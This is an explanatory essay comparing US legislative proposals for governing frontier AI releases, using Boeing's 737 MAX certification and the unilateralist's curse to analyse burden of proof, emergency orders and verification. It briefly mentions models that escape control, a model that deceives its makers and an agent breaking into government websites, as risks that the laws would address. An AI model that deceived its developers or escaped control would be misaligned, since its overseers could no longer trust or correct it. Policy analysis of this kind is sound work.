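Several groups had to be satisfied before Boeing's 737 MAX could carry passengers. Boeing's engineers assessed its safety. Other Boeing employees, whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised to act on its behalf, checked much of that work. The FAA issued the certificate, and foreign regulators largely accepted its judgment.

They all depended on what Boeing knew and chose to pass on. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights. In 2019 the *Seattle Times* reported that the safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still contained the lower figure. In both crashes, a faulty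 reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly.

In 2020, the transportation committee of the House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. It also cited a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. These employees were supposed to be a separate check, but Boeing paid their salaries, and 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure.

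The FAA failed in a second way after the first crash, when it had much better information. It estimated in its own analysis that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after that analysis. Even with independent evidence, someone would have had to be willing to act on it while thousands of passengers were boarding the aircraft every day.

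American airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash, flying mostly aircraft approved under the same system, so this history doesn't show that delegation always fails. When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical software. A law on frontier models could borrow both rules. The disclosure rule would matter more, because what an AI developer knows about its model changes with every week of testing.

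### One release is enough

When several developers can each build a similar model and no one can stop them all, any one decider can clear the model, even if nobody has adopted that seemingly reckless rule.

When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this problem. Suppose five developers can each release a similar model that is too dangerous, and each independently has a 20% chance of judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even if all five are careful and public-spirited. That chance would fall to 20% only if each developer's chance of misjudging its model were about 4.4%.

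Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by acting only if most of the group would. A developer that thinks its model is safe could ask why four equally capable rivals are holding theirs back. This is good advice for a company with honest doubts, but it works only if the rivals reveal that they have such a model. A company that expects to win the market by releasing first also has a reason to discount their caution.

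Shared evidence makes a release less likely when any developer can release alone, whereas it makes one more likely when the whole group must agree. If all five developers relied on the same test, the chance of any release would fall to 20%, but if one released, all five would. The curse also applies to vetoes. If five bodies can each veto a safe model and each independently does so by mistake 10% of the time, at least one will veto it 41% of the time.

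A group of developers needs a common rule most before the first of them publishes open weights.

### Six proposals

The proposals below give the five powers to different bodies. The Great American AI Act isn't in the table because its sponsors turned its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Tolerable risk | Capability threshold | Measurement | Ruling | Enforcement and reversal |
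|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, for halts only | Developer | Developer and registered evaluators | Developer; a federal judge can halt a model if the Commerce Department asks | Federal courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Developer, within federal minimum rules | Developer and a licensed verifier | Developer; the Secretary of Commerce can halt a model | The Secretary's own hearing, then federal courts |
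| Pramila Jayapal's charters | Unsettled | Unsettled | Government test facilities | Federal approval before release | Federal inspectors |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's ban | Congress: none for superintelligence | Congress for superintelligence; a new department for other advanced models | New department | New department | New department and criminal courts |
| Dean Ball's licensed bodies | Private body, under a government licence | Private body | Private body | Developer; the private body can refuse a certificate | Government, by revoking licences; courts, through damages |

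None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Anthropic's bill is a private draft that the company has shown to members of Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. They split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

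Jayapal, a Democratic representative, has published an outline but no bill text. The ban was still in committee in November, according to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, made his proposal in a 2025 paper.

Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Any law he opposes therefore needs a good deal of Republican support.

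### Who has to prove what

When the evidence about a model's danger is unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The model goes on sale if the government must prove it dangerous, and is held back if the developer must prove it safe.

The burden of proof also determines what happens to models that nobody examines. Suppose an agency clears 20% of the dangerous models it examines and restricts 10% of the safe ones, but has enough staff to examine only half the models that developers want to release. If the agency can only halt models, the unexamined half is released, so 60% of dangerous models get through and 5% of safe ones are blocked. If every model needs the agency's approval, the unexamined half waits, so only 10% of dangerous models get through but 55% of safe ones are held back.

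To halt a model under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the department couldn't halt a model by itself even if its officials were convinced of the danger.

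If the department and a judge must both agree to restrict a model, either of them can clear it. If each independently missed 20% of dangerous models and wrongly judged 10% of safe ones dangerous, together they would leave 36% of dangerous models on sale and restrict only 1% of safe ones. The judge would mostly rely on the department's evidence, so the real figures would be less extreme, but the design still guards more against restricting safe models than against clearing dangerous ones.

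Critics therefore object that the bar is too high and that the company that drafted it would be subject to it, a concern that The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* raises. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed caused deaths on that scale or a billion dollars in damage. An agent that broke into one government website after another might never give the department grounds to act. The draft also covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's policy framework named a fourth catastrophic risk, AI that accelerates AI development, but the draft doesn't include it as grounds for a halt.

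Anthropic's spokesperson called the policies "sensible" and consistent with that framework. The company could make a better reply by pointing to June 2026, when officials took its Fable 5 model offline, apparently by mistake, using export controls, which are much easier to use than the power in the draft. The draft's bar also applies to foreseeable harm, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. But a judge can weigh a danger of well under $1 billion as easily as a larger one, so requiring a court order doesn't justify such a high figure.

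Anthropic may also have resisted a stronger power in a Senate draft. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report, from unnamed sources, that the bipartisan draft stalled over disagreements with the company. One was Anthropic's objection to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power". Anthropic publicly asks for a power to halt models, but if the report is right, it has also been bargaining hard over the limits of that power.

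Rep. Pramila Jayapal's outline would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to demonstrate a high-risk system's safety in an isolated government facility before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would also need a charter to operate and would have to renew it every ten years. A new authority would grant charters to companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would decide on larger ones.

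Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, defends the idea by noting that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to meet public terms. The comparison supports approval by an agency much better than approval by Congress, because a federal agency now charters national banks. In 1832, renewing the charter of the Second Bank of the United States became a fight between President Andrew Jackson and his opponents, and Jackson vetoed the renewal bill. An AI company seeking a charter from Congress would have a strong reason to donate to its members and to avoid criticizing the majority. The outline also doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter.

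### Orders before hearings

A burden of proof that works well in ordinary cases can be dangerous in an emergency, because the evidence may arrive too late. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) therefore lets the Secretary of Commerce act first and prove the case afterwards.

Large developers would write their own safety frameworks under federal minimum rules. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

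Suppose a verifier finds such a risk on 1 March, and the case proceeds as slowly as the bill allows:

1. By 4 March the verifier reports to the Secretary, who issues a provisional order the same day. The developer must stop at once. The Secretary should normally give it notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. By 14 March the developer asks for a hearing. The Secretary must share the evidence behind the order and show that it is adequate.
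3. By 13 April the Secretary decides the case.
4. On 18 April, 45 days after it took effect, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.
5. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on new findings.

Ordinarily, only the final order can be challenged in court. A developer could therefore lose its model for 45 days before a judge considered whether the order was justified, compared with the 19 days that users lost Fable 5. The hearing would be a weak substitute for court review because the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision about the Secretary's own order. A developer that suspected political revenge would probably have to wait too, since the bill's exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law itself and to the Secretary's authority under it.

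The bill's defenders can reply that a dangerous agent may do its damage in an afternoon. They can also point to protections that Anthropic didn't have in June: the Secretary must describe the danger, say what would end the order, inform Congress within three days and withdraw the order if the risk passes. But Congress could keep the fast order and still let a judge review it within a week. Federal judges can already issue temporary orders within hours, before hearing the other side, and must then hold a prompt hearing. Anthropic's draft could therefore work in an emergency too, if the department had its evidence ready.

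Appeals under the FRONTIER Act go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Judges there could develop expertise, and developers couldn't choose a friendlier court. The district judge would consider only whether the Secretary's order was unlawful or unreasonable, and at that stage the developer would have to show that it was. Jayapal's charters would give a large company even less protection, because no court can order Congress to grant a charter.

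The FRONTIER Act also bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made the June export controls harder to impose, but perhaps not impossible. Officials who cited "national security" without details could have claimed to fear something smaller than a catastrophe.

### Gaps in the FRONTIER Act

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the FRONTIER Act because it would give the government a lot of information but let it act only on large events. Developers would have to report a stolen model or one that deceived its makers, even if no one had been hurt. But the Secretary couldn't halt a model over a serious danger that was still some way off.

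Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification and supports the bill, makes a similar criticism. It wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses early. The sponsors reply that verifiers would do this by recommending corrections and judging the developer's response. The developer would have 14 days to say what it intended to do. How well this answers the criticism depends on regulations not yet written, because the bill leaves them to decide when corrections become compulsory.

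The size limits create another gap. A developer has to earn more than $50 million over three years before it needs even a safety framework. An investor-funded company could spend $20 billion on a powerful model, use it only internally, and remain exempt because it sold nothing. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against the company, but there would be no verifier inside it to warn the Secretary. A second LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that officials could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

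Even a valid order couldn't apply to every copy of a model. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, and it covers new models trained largely on the restricted model's answers. But it doesn't bind an unaffiliated person who works alone and has already downloaded the model's open weights.

The bill is stricter than some company policies about comparisons with rivals' models. A developer probably couldn't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model provides the same information, because the exemption for public information covers only what people can find without an AI model.

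Its test of acceptable safeguards is looser. A model with $30 billion in expected benefits could pass with almost $30 billion in expected catastrophic harm, even if the benefits went to software companies and the harm to hospital patients.

### Should states be able to refuse?

A federal law could remove some deciders as well as add others. The most disputed part of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

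Companies reply that 50 sets of rules would be very expensive and that the strictest state could end up deciding for the country. This objection has some merit when states can veto models. If five states could each block a model, and each independently blocked 10% of safe ones by mistake, 41% of safe models would be blocked in at least one state. But the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require documents, audits and reports, and duplicate paperwork is a much smaller burden than a veto.

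The sponsors made concessions to their critics. The FRONTIER Act would block only state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Trahan's office says this limit persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group, to support the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that wants compulsory audits, had concerns about the earlier draft but called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Trahan's rewrite would go further and displace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

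### Banning superintelligence

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, taking that decision away from all later deciders. They define superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need the department's approval before deployment. The department could order a dangerous system taken offline or disabled, and some offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

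The bill's definition is open to obvious objections. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, so regulators would have to decide when a model had become better at enough of them. The second half of the definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. A developer might also find out only after training a model that the bill forbids it.

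Supporters can answer that the line's exact position matters less because the department would stop developers well before they reached it. That is a good answer, but it means that the department's approval decisions would constrain developers more than the line would. The department would still have to set thresholds, choose tests and weigh false clearances against false restrictions, as any other regulator would.

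A permanent ban also leaves no way for better evidence to change the answer. In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. Such a ban would still put the burden of proof on developers, but would allow them to meet it.

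Neither version would bind foreign developers without a treaty, which Sanders and Casar's bill calls for. If a national ban stopped three of the five developers in the earlier example, the chance that the dangerous model would be released would fall from 67% to 36%. That is still a high risk for anyone who believes that a single release could end humanity.

### Licensed private bodies

Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relies least on government officials to judge models. Government would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could apply to any one of them for a certificate. If the developer got the certificate and kept to the standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model couldn't sue the developer for damages. Government would supervise the bodies and could revoke their licences.

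The private body could refuse a certificate, but the developer could still release the model without one. The developer in the earlier example thought there was a 40% chance that its model was dangerous. It expected to lose $0.8 billion through damages and lost customers if it released the model, and $1.8 billion in sales if it didn't. It would therefore release the model even without a certificate, because protection from lawsuits would be worth at most $0.8 billion to it. A voluntary system can encourage companies to be careful, but it can't stop one that is determined to release a model. Ball's design also includes no emergency power, so someone else would have to hold it.

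Critics fear that the private bodies would compete for customers by being lenient, as the credit-rating agencies did. Ball answers that a lenient body could lose its licence, and its customers would then lose their legal protection. A developer would therefore have a reason to choose a body strict enough to keep its licence. Fathom also defends competition under the FRONTIER Act, arguing that rival verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a test, and that officials can remove verifiers whose work fails.

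Both replies assume that officials will notice bad work in time. If a lenient verifier's approvals create a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, it has about an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and during those years it will look efficient. The threat of losing its licence after a catastrophe may not outweigh ten years of fees.

The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting officials order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat sent technicians to repeat pollution readings. It would also encourage verifiers to report problems, by letting a verifier keep its licence after a failure if it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the developer would still hire the verifier, and the bill would protect the verifier from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. If officials didn't repeat the tests themselves,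 two parties could still sign a clearance based on one company's evidence, as happened at Boeing.
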